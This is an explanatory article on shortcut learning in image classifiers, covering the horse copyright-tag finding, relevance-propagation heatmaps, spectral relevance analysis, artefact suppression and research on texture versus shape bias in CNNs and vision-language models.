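The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It has 20 categories, including horse, boat and sofa, and a picture can belong to several.

The first classifier used Fisher vectors, a method that was popular before neural networks replaced it. It shrinks the picture, turns it grey, and summarises the edges in each of thousands of small overlapping patches with 80 numbers. A statistical model fitted to the training pictures supplies 256 typical kinds of patch. The Fisher vector records how the patches in a picture differ from each kind, on average and in their spread, which takes 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. The program computes one Fisher vector for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, which makes 8 × 40,960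 = 327,680 numbers. For each category, a linear classifier then multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

This is not a neural network. Engineers designed the edge summaries by hand, and the labels affect only the weights in the last step.

The second classifier was a deep convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, which means they continued its training on the new categories.

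They scored both classifiers on the 2007 test pictures by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. Average precision is not the same as the percentage of correct answers.

| Category | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
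| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The difference on horses was not statistically significant. Anyone using these scores to find where the Fisher vector classifier behaved oddly would have started with birds, dogs and sheep, and the horse category would have looked like one of its successes.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it on a car

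In the heatmaps, the deep network's most relevant pixels lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were concentrated in the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a source tag. The researchers checked the collection and found such tags along the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from one horse-themed online archive. The tags appeared in both the training and test pictures, and nobody had reported them in almost a decade.

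Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier detected a horse in that image only after they pasted in the tag.

These edits show that the tag could decide the answer, but the published examples are single pictures. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network. This comparison supports the edits but is weaker evidence on its own, because the tagged photographs all came from one archive and may have been easier to classify for other reasons.

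A classifier that used only the tag would rank a fifth of the horse pictures correctly and the rest at random, so its average precision would be far below 80%. This classifier must therefore have used other cues for the untagged pictures, and some of those may also work on new photographs. So Lapuschkin and colleagues probably go too far when they write that it is likely to miss horses in the real world.

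Other categories had their own cues. For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon counted against the label because they covered the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", whereas the deep network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector method stores each quarter of the picture in a separate set of numbers, which makes it easy to put large weights on whatever appears regularly in one corner. The 2007 collection is also small and not very varied. The deep network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects. The two classifiers also learned from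 different editions of PASCAL VOC, and the tag may have been rarer in the later one.

### How relevance propagation produces a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's output. It treats the score for "horse" as a quantity to divide up, first among the units in the last layer, then among the units that feed them, and so on down to the pixels. The pixel scores should add up to the original output:

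Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p and f(x) is the score for picture x. This is the conservation rule. To move relevance from unit j down to the units i that feed it, the method uses

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the output of i multiplied by the weight between them. The sum over k is the total contribution to unit j. Each unit therefore passes its relevance down to the units below it in proportion to their contributions.

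In a simple example, a network has three input pixels with values 3, 1 and 1. The first hidden unit adds pixels 1 and 2 to get 4. The second adds pixels 2 and 3 to get 2. The output is twice the first unit plus the second, which is 8 + 2 = 10.

The backward pass assigns a relevance of 8 to the first hidden unit and 2 to the second. Three quarters of the first unit's input came from pixel 1, so pixel 1 gets 6 of the 8 and pixel 2 gets the other 2. The second unit's relevance splits evenly between pixels 2 and 3, which get 1 each. The totals for pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10.

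An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how steeply the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. In this network the output equals 2p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃, so the slopes are 2, 3 and 1, and pixel 2 ranks highest. Both results are correct, because pixel 1 supplied most of this particular score, but a small change to pixel 2 would alter the score the most.

The conservation rule allows the relevance to be divided in more than one way. Lapuschkin and colleagues used several versions of the formula, including a "flat" rule that gives every input of a unit an equal share, however much it contributed. Applying the flat rule to the last step of the example gives the pixels relevances of 4, 5 and 1.

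| Pixel | Value | Relevance by contribution | Relevance with a flat last step | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both relevance columns add up to 10, but they differ in which pixel is most relevant. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers used the flat rule to spread each patch's relevance over its pixels. This made the heatmaps blurry, but they were still clear enough to pick out a corner of the picture.

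Negative contributions can also make the relevance scores very large. If a unit receives 51 from one input and −50 from another, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 10 is split into 510 and −500. One version of the rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. Another, which the researchers used for the deep network, handles positive and negative contributions separately.

In the three-pixel network, each pixel's relevance is how much the output would fall if that pixel were set to zero. In general, though, a heatmap divides up the score for the original picture and need not show how the score would change if part of the picture were removed. Suppose a unit's output cannot exceed 10, and a horse and a tag each add 10 to its input. Relevance propagation gives 5 to each, but removing either one leaves the output at 10.

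Relevance propagation needs the classifier's weights, but the heatmap it produces is not a mechanistic explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, and that one can compute a heatmap without understanding any individual neuron. The method uses the classifier's internals only to suggest a shortcut explanation.

### Sorting the heatmaps into strategies

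A person can look through a few dozen heatmaps but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps for one category into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the category.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
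3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. This produces a table W in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D lists how many links each heatmap has. Use them to judge how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at a few pictures from each group and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses the fact that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups in a network. If four heatmaps are linked in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now zero, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. The researchers looked for such jumps in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version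 of L.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the analysis found four strategies for "horse":

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events
- a source tag in a wide picture.

The second and fourth strategies use the same cue. The method grouped them separately because it compares where the relevance lies, and the tag lands in a different place when upright and wide pictures are squeezed into the same square. So groups of similar heatmaps need not match cues one to one. A person also still has to recognise the text in the corner as a tag and decide that the classifier shouldn't rely on it, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the summary appears "without any human interaction".

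The grouping also depends on using heatmaps. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves, the groups reflected colours and composition, and the tag did not stand out. The deep network's heatmaps for "horse" formed a single connected group.

No single explanation of the Fisher vector classifier therefore covers all the horse pictures. "It recognises horses" may be a fair explanation for the first group, but it is wrong for the tagged photograph that the researchers edited, because the classifier no longer detected the horse after they removed only the tag. A test score averages over all of these cases. The strategies can also combine within a picture, because the classifier's last step adds up evidence from the whole image. In a tagged photograph with a very clear horse and rider, removing the tag might lower the classifier's horse score without changing its answer.

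The hurdles are a less certain case. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that only the Fisher vector classifier used them, although both classifiers found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The deep network's heatmaps were concentrated on the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and horses photographed from the front in mid-jump tend to appear in a pose that the network handled well. They make a good case that this comparison confounds hurdles with pose. But their evidence that the deep network ignored the hurdles also comes from heatmaps, and erasing the hurdles would have tested this more directly.

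### The deep network's own shortcut

The deep network also relied on a shortcut, in its case for aeroplanes. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had scaled each photograph and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a wide photograph of a plane in flight, this added plain blue bands above and below. The heatmaps for one small group of aeroplane pictures concentrated on those bands.

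Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. Spectral relevance analysis drew their attention to it because the aeroplane heatmaps fell into unusually distinct groups.

They tested the idea by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue less still, though sky blue raised the score slightly in two pictures they show individually. When they tried the same fills on pictures without aeroplanes, strips of plain, sky-like colour tended to raise the aeroplane score, especially above and below the picture, where a photograph of something in the sky would have empty space.

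This is good evidence that the network used smooth borders as one cue. It was probably a minor one, since most of the relevance for aeroplanes fell on the planes themselves. The results are also only changes in average score, so we can't tell from them how often the label would change.

The people who prepared the pictures had created this cue. It was not in the original photographs, so even a careful inspection of the collection would not have found it.

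### How far to trust a heatmap

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude from the long-unnoticed tag that "model analysis from observations does not work". This doesn't follow, because the tag went unnoticed while people were comparing test scores, and pasting it onto a car is also an observation of the classifier's behaviour. The heatmap's contribution was the idea of trying the tag. This raises the questions of how often heatmaps provide such ideas and how often the ideas are wrong.

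In 2018, Julius Adebayo and several colleagues proposed a simple check for heatmaps meant to explain an image network's decisions. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change completely. Some methods passed, including plain gradients, but heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again produced heatmaps that looked sensible. A heatmap can therefore resemble a good explanation just because it picks out edges in the picture.

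The check applies to one method at a time, so the failure of guided backpropagation is not by itself evidence against relevance propagation. It does undermine the common practice of judging heatmaps by whether they highlight what a person would consider important. A heatmap that outlines a horse would meet that standard even if it came from a network with random weights.

A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), is closer to the problem of the tag because it tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The researchers planted artificial cues in pictures and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They examined three kinds of explanation: heatmaps and similar scores for parts of the input, tests of whether a named concept affects the output,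 and lists of the training examples that mattered most. None was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heatmap methods could also wrongly indicate that a model depended on a planted cue when it did not.

The two kinds of error differ in how much harm they do. If a heatmap wrongly highlights a tag, researchers can cut out the tag, see that the classifier's output doesn't change, and reject the tag as an explanation. On this view, researchers use the heatmap only to find a possible cue, which they then test by editing the picture. This is a good defence of the main results about horses and aeroplanes, because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both cues by changing pictures.

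Testing a suspected cue does not help with missed cues, since a person who sees nothing suspicious has nothing to test. The tag was an easy case because it was a small piece of text that stayed near the edge of the picture, where anyone who looked could recognise it. A blurred background is not confined to a small area, and a heatmap that highlighted the blur would look much like one that highlighted the scenery. LIME has the same difficulty with overall brightness.

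*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It also notes that there is no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods, so the studies may disagree partly because they measure success differently. Until that is settled, a heatmap with nothing odd in it is weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts.

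### Shortcuts in ImageNet and attempts to remove them

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied spectral relevance analysis to VGG-16, a standard network, and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. There were too many categories to inspect the eigenvalues of each by hand, so they scored how cleanly the heatmaps in each category separate into groups and looked first at the high-scoring categories.

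They found many candidates:

- a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks
- Chinese characters across the middle of pictures of cartons
- a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes
- the pattern of cut lines laid over pictures of jigsaw puzzles
- the same computer-drawn lid in many pictures of laptops
- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles
- men's bare chests in pictures of swimming trunks.

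To check the score, they examined by hand the 20 categories with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score strongly indicated an artefact, but a low score did not rule one out. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit at a time. The network trained with coloured 8s often misclassified other coloured digits as 8s, but its score was close to zero.

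Looking for unusual activity inside the network did not work either, at least in the form they tried. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another collection and trained a network on that collection. A method that flags pictures with unusual internal activations did barely better than chance at finding the patched ones, but it worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "aeroplane". Their explanation is that a patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual, which makes a natural shortcut harder to find than deliberate sabotage.

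Anders and colleagues tried two ways of removing an artefact's influence. In the first, they continued training with the artefact added to pictures from every category, so that it no longer indicated any one of them. To measure the effect, they added the artefact to every picture in a validation set covering 100 categories.

When the jigsaw pattern was added to every picture, a comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the retrained network got back to about 50%. Retraining also helped clearly with the Chinese characters and slightly with the mannequin heads. It made almost no difference with the garbage truck watermark, because adding the watermark had hardly harmed either network. This surprised the researchers, since the watermark had been prominent in the heatmaps. The watermark may still have helped the network recognise real garbage trucks, where other cues also indicate a garbage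 truck. But the heatmaps suggested a much stronger shortcut than the edited pictures did.

The second method requires no retraining. It assumes that the artefact corresponds to one direction v among the activations in some layer of the network, where v has length 1. The researchers estimate v from pictures with and without the artefact, and then replace the activations x of every picture with

x − v(v·x) + v(v·z),

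where z is the average for clean pictures. This fixes the amount of the artefact at its clean average and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If the artefact affected only the first of two activations, and its clean average were 2, then (7, 3) would become (2, 3).

The best layer for suppressing an artefact depended on the artefact. Simple ones that always occupied the same pixels, such as the laptop lid, were easier to suppress in early layers, while mannequin heads and bare chests, which vary from picture to picture, were easier to suppress in later ones. Access to the network's internals was useful here because a bare chest is hard to edit out of a photograph.

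The researchers also tested the method on photographs of skin conditions, where colourful plasters appear only beside harmless moles. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. When they added the plaster direction to the activations in one middle layer, the average probability for the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction brought it back to 0.96. The correction removed the same direction that they had just added, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that such a test cannot show whether that direction stands for plasters. To check this, they relied on heatmaps, which looked right in a later layer but were more diffuse in the middle one.

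The correction was harder with photographs of faces. A network that sorted them into men and women used shirt collars as a sign of a man. The researchers had to estimate the collar direction from photographs of men, because few of the women wore collars. Suppressing this direction also reduced the relevance of uncovered ears, and in photographs of women the method also treated a pearl necklace and some long hair as collars. Overall accuracy fell, but that alone doesn't mean the correction failed, because collars were a useful cue in the test photographs too. A better test would use photographs in which women wear collars as often as men do.

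## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

Unlike a copyright tag on a photo of a horse, fur is part of the animal, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could be using a shortcut or a good cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) pictures that combined the shape of one category with the surface texture of another. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while the CNNs mostly used texture. Other researchers later removed texture instead of setting it against shape, and found that networks needed it less than this result suggested. The two findings are compatible because a network can prefer a cue without depending on it.

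### The cat with elephant skin

Earlier studies had found some evidence against the common assumption that a convolutional network combines edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. The sketch result is hard to interpret, though, because a network trained on photographs may do badly on anything that doesn't look like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem with their own silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. They needed pictures that looked more like photographs but had conflicting shape and texture.

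They made these with style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the surface of another. It relies on a network that has already learned to classify images. For a photograph of a cat, the program records how strongly the network's units respond at each position. For a close-up of elephant skin, it records only how strongly each pair of units responds together, added up over all positions:

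Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p),

where aᵢ(p) is the response of unit i at position p. Rearranging large patches of the skin would barely change these sums, so they describe a texture without its layout. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its responses resemble the cat's at each position and its sums resemble those of the skin.

The researchers tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, on the image of a cat with elephant skin. The network had given the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the altered image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

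For the full experiment, the researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks being tested classified correctly. They then made 1,280 combinations, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

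Ten people took this test. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Across all nine experiments in the study, 97 people completed 48,560 trials.

### Computing shape bias

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

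shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

Suppose a network labels 100 conflict pictures, choosing the shape's category for 12, the texture's category for 48 and another category for 40. Its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48) = 20%. A network that chose the shape's category 4 times, the texture's category 16 times and another category 80 times would also have a shape bias of 20%, although it recognised very little.

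People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among standard networks trained on ImageNet, the shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network trained on a different dataset, Open Images, showed a similar preference for texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave people. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly as before, and those told to ignore shape and go by texture still often chose the shape. In another control, the researchers avoided style transfer and instead filled object outlines with texture, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Geirhos and colleagues consider these pictures harder to interpret because they separate the two cues less cleanly, but the result suggests that the size of the texture bias depends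 partly on how the pictures are made.

### Training on stylised pictures

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet, training does little to make a network use shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A cat kept its outline, but unrelated brushstrokes replaced its fur. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the conflict pictures, so that the results would not depend on a single method.

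A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Both networks had the same architecture, so convolution alone does not cause a texture bias. The researchers concluded that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

They also compared accuracy on both kinds of picture. The figures below are top-5 accuracies, the share of pictures for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

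| ResNet-50 trained on | Ordinary photographs | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylised pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network trained on stylised pictures classified photographs far better than the one trained on photographs classified stylised pictures. It also coped better with most distortions, including noise and low contrast, although blur harmed it more. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was ten percentage points lower, so texture had been useful there. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on photographs gave slightly higher accuracy than training on photographs alone.

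### A classifier that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot recognise a whole shape. Their network, BagNet, looks at small square patches of a picture separately, computes how strongly each patch supports each category, and averages the results:

score for category c = (1/N) Σₚ e_c(patch p),

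where N is the number of patches and e_c is the evidence for c. The formula takes no account of where the patches are. A picture of five separate wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture. It reached 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17, about the same as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for patches of only 9 by 9, but 10.0% when that version was trained and tested on stylised pictures. So a classifier can get most ImageNet photographs right from small local details, but stylising the pictures removes much of the information it uses.

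Ordinary networks can combine information from the whole picture, so they may not work the way BagNets do. Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities. They rebuilt photographs as textures, keeping local details but scrambling the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these pictures much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also masked patches one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated patches add up exactly. In VGG-16, they nearly added up for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts. VGG-16 therefore comes closer than the deeper networks to adding up local details.

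Small details can be shapes or shortcuts rather than textures. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes, and book jackets by the text on the cover. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold up the tench they catch. The fingers are a shortcut, much like the copyright tag.

### Why ordinary training favours texture

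Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for networks to learn. Some of their images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. They trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. The texture bias therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet.

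One cause of texture bias was random cropping, a standard form of augmentation that cuts out a random part of each training picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a cat usually contains fur but rarely the whole outline. Replacing random crops with central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Other kinds of augmentation reduced the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues kept random cropping and added changes one after another, with these results for ResNet-50:

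| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| With larger crops as well | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| With stronger augmentation and longer training as well | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

None of these changes involved paintings. People see objects in dim light, out of focus and in odd colours, so the researchers suggest that human and machine vision may differ mainly because of differences between what people see and what models are trained on.

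The training objective, meaning the task that a network learns, probably mattered less than the alterations made to the training pictures. SimCLR learns without category labels, by matching different altered versions of the same picture, and a ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels gave 21.9%, and 40.4% with SimCLR's alterations.

A network trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated also had a higher shape bias than the ordinary network, at 32.3%, mainly because it recognised fewer textures. It chose the texture's category for 29.8% of the conflict pictures, compared with 48.2% for the ordinary network. It was hardly better at recognising shapes, choosing the shape's category for 14.2% of the pictures, compared with 13.5%.

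Changing the architecture had modest effects. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, left the score at about 20%.

Hermann and colleagues also froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary training and trained linear classifiers to read either the shape or the texture category of a conflict picture from the activations. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers recovered the shape for 77.9% of pictures and the texture for 65.6%. From near the end of ResNet-50, they recovered the shape for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. The final stages of both networks lost some of the information about shape. A network can therefore classify a picture as an elephant while its activations still contain enough information to identify the cat.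 However, a linear classifier might identify the cat from small contours, such as its ears, as well as from its whole outline.

More recent work supports the view that training matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how human vision develops, using three datasets ranging from 0.28 to 1.5 million images. It usually reports the median of the per-category scores, so its numbers are not strictly comparable with averages over all images.

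### Objections to the conflict pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the design of the conflict test, which they argue was unfair to both networks and people.

One objection is that style transfer copied colours, contours and parts of silhouettes along with the textures. In one example, a boat is covered in a texture made from chairs, and parts of the chairs are still recognisable. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to those small shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the images don't fully separate shape from texture, and introduces another benchmark.

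Another objection to the original test is that the texture covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network combines evidence from the whole picture, so evidence for the texture's category could come from a far larger area than evidence for the shape's. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this directly by removing the texture from the background and keeping it on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures raised scores on the original test. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to represent shape better.

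Finally, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which could plausibly have encouraged them to match shapes. Neither study measured how large this effect was. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment but did not show people the conflict pictures. Repeating the original test with written names would show whether the icons affected people's answers.

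### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a network to choose between cues. A cue may determine the choice because it is conspicuous, even if the network could do without it. They therefore tested networks by removing cues.

They took 50 pictures from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
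- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but mostly preserves outlines.
- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture. They could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as right only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

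| | Reduced texture | Disrupted global shape | Disrupted local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.647 |
| EfficientNet | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.240 |
| CLIP | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.758 |

The standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the original pictures correctly but only about 26% after the finer shuffle, so it retained 0.276 of its accuracy. Filtering the texture reduced accuracy much less. Most networks lost little accuracy on grey pictures, where the standard ResNet-50 retained 0.924 of its accuracy.

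Newer training helped a great deal. It raised what ResNet-50 retained without local shape from 0.276 to 0.618, with no change to the architecture. Even with newer training, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did very badly on finely shuffled pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people overall.

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on several collections of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The networks trained on photographs performed worst when local shape was removed. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for one trained on chest X-rays, which are grey. Those trained on satellite images depended most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Training on ImageNet first made the satellite networks less sensitive to the loss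 of texture and colour, so some of the difference came from training.

### Problems with the removal test

The removal test also has weaknesses. The researchers chose most of the 800 pictures because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network can still classify them correctly when one is removed. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, its average retained accuracy was 0.62 with reduced texture and 0.24 with disrupted local shape. Texture therefore mattered much more than the chosen pictures suggested. The larger test was also a different task, because it included telling dog breeds apart, where surface detail helps more than in telling a dog from a truck. But the order of the cues stayed the same, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

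The test also removed less of the texture than of the shape. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This difference partly explains the gap between 0.795 and 0.276. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the outlines.

Shuffling also gives every square new edges. Shuffled pictures received a perfect score for preserved texture, but the formulas cap that score at 1, so the added edges could not have changed it. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the edges by copying the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's retained accuracy to 0.540, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.069. The lines also interrupted some real contours, but they clearly caused part of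 the drop in accuracy.

Modern training often involves blanking out rectangles or pasting in pieces of other pictures, so it might have helped mainly by making networks less sensitive to such edges. The grid-line results are some evidence against this. With the 8 by 8 lines, the modern ResNet-50 retained 0.554 of its accuracy, hardly more than the standard one, but after shuffling it retained 0.344, five times as much as the standard one.

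It is also unclear how large the "local shapes" are. Each square in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so a window of 33 by 33 pixels, the size of BagNet's largest patches, fits entirely inside a square in (37 − 33 + 1)² = 25 of 37² = 1,369 positions, or about 2%. In the 3 by 3 grid, where squares are about 75 pixels wide, the share is about 33%. A network that used only patches of this size could therefore do fairly well after the coarse shuffle and badly after the fine one, as the standard ResNet-50 did. Even after the fine shuffle, 61% of 9 by 9 pixel windows would stay intact, so very fine texture alone would not easily explain the result. These calculations ignore the useful fragments in windows that cross an edge, but they suggest that Burgert and colleagues' "local shape" and BagNet's local details may be much the same thing.

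### Vision-language models

A vision-language model connects an image network, called the encoder, to a language model, so that people can ask it questions about pictures. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed many of these models the original conflict pictures and asked them to choose among the 16 categories (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). The models, most of them from 2023 and early 2024, included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

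The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but far below the 96% for people. Most of the models also scored higher than the CLIP encoder that many of them used, which scored roughly 60%. When the researchers asked for short descriptions instead, the average hardly changed, though one model scored only 38.2%.

The wording of the question also mattered. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for more effective prompts. Across these experiments, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. It was easier to push the models towards texture than further towards shape. The search used the same pictures as the final test, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how well they would work on new pictures. People can also change their answers when instructed,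 but those whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

A single shape-bias score for a vision-language model is therefore incomplete without the prompt used to obtain it. A claim that the model classifies by shape has to specify which prompts it covers, as well as which images.

To find the source of the preference, Gavrikov and colleagues compared complete models with their encoders. Adding the language model changed shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, so the encoders must have preserved both cues to some extent. In three models they examined more closely, a single answer received nearly all of the probability. In one of these, shape and texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases, so the language model seemed to discard one of the cues.

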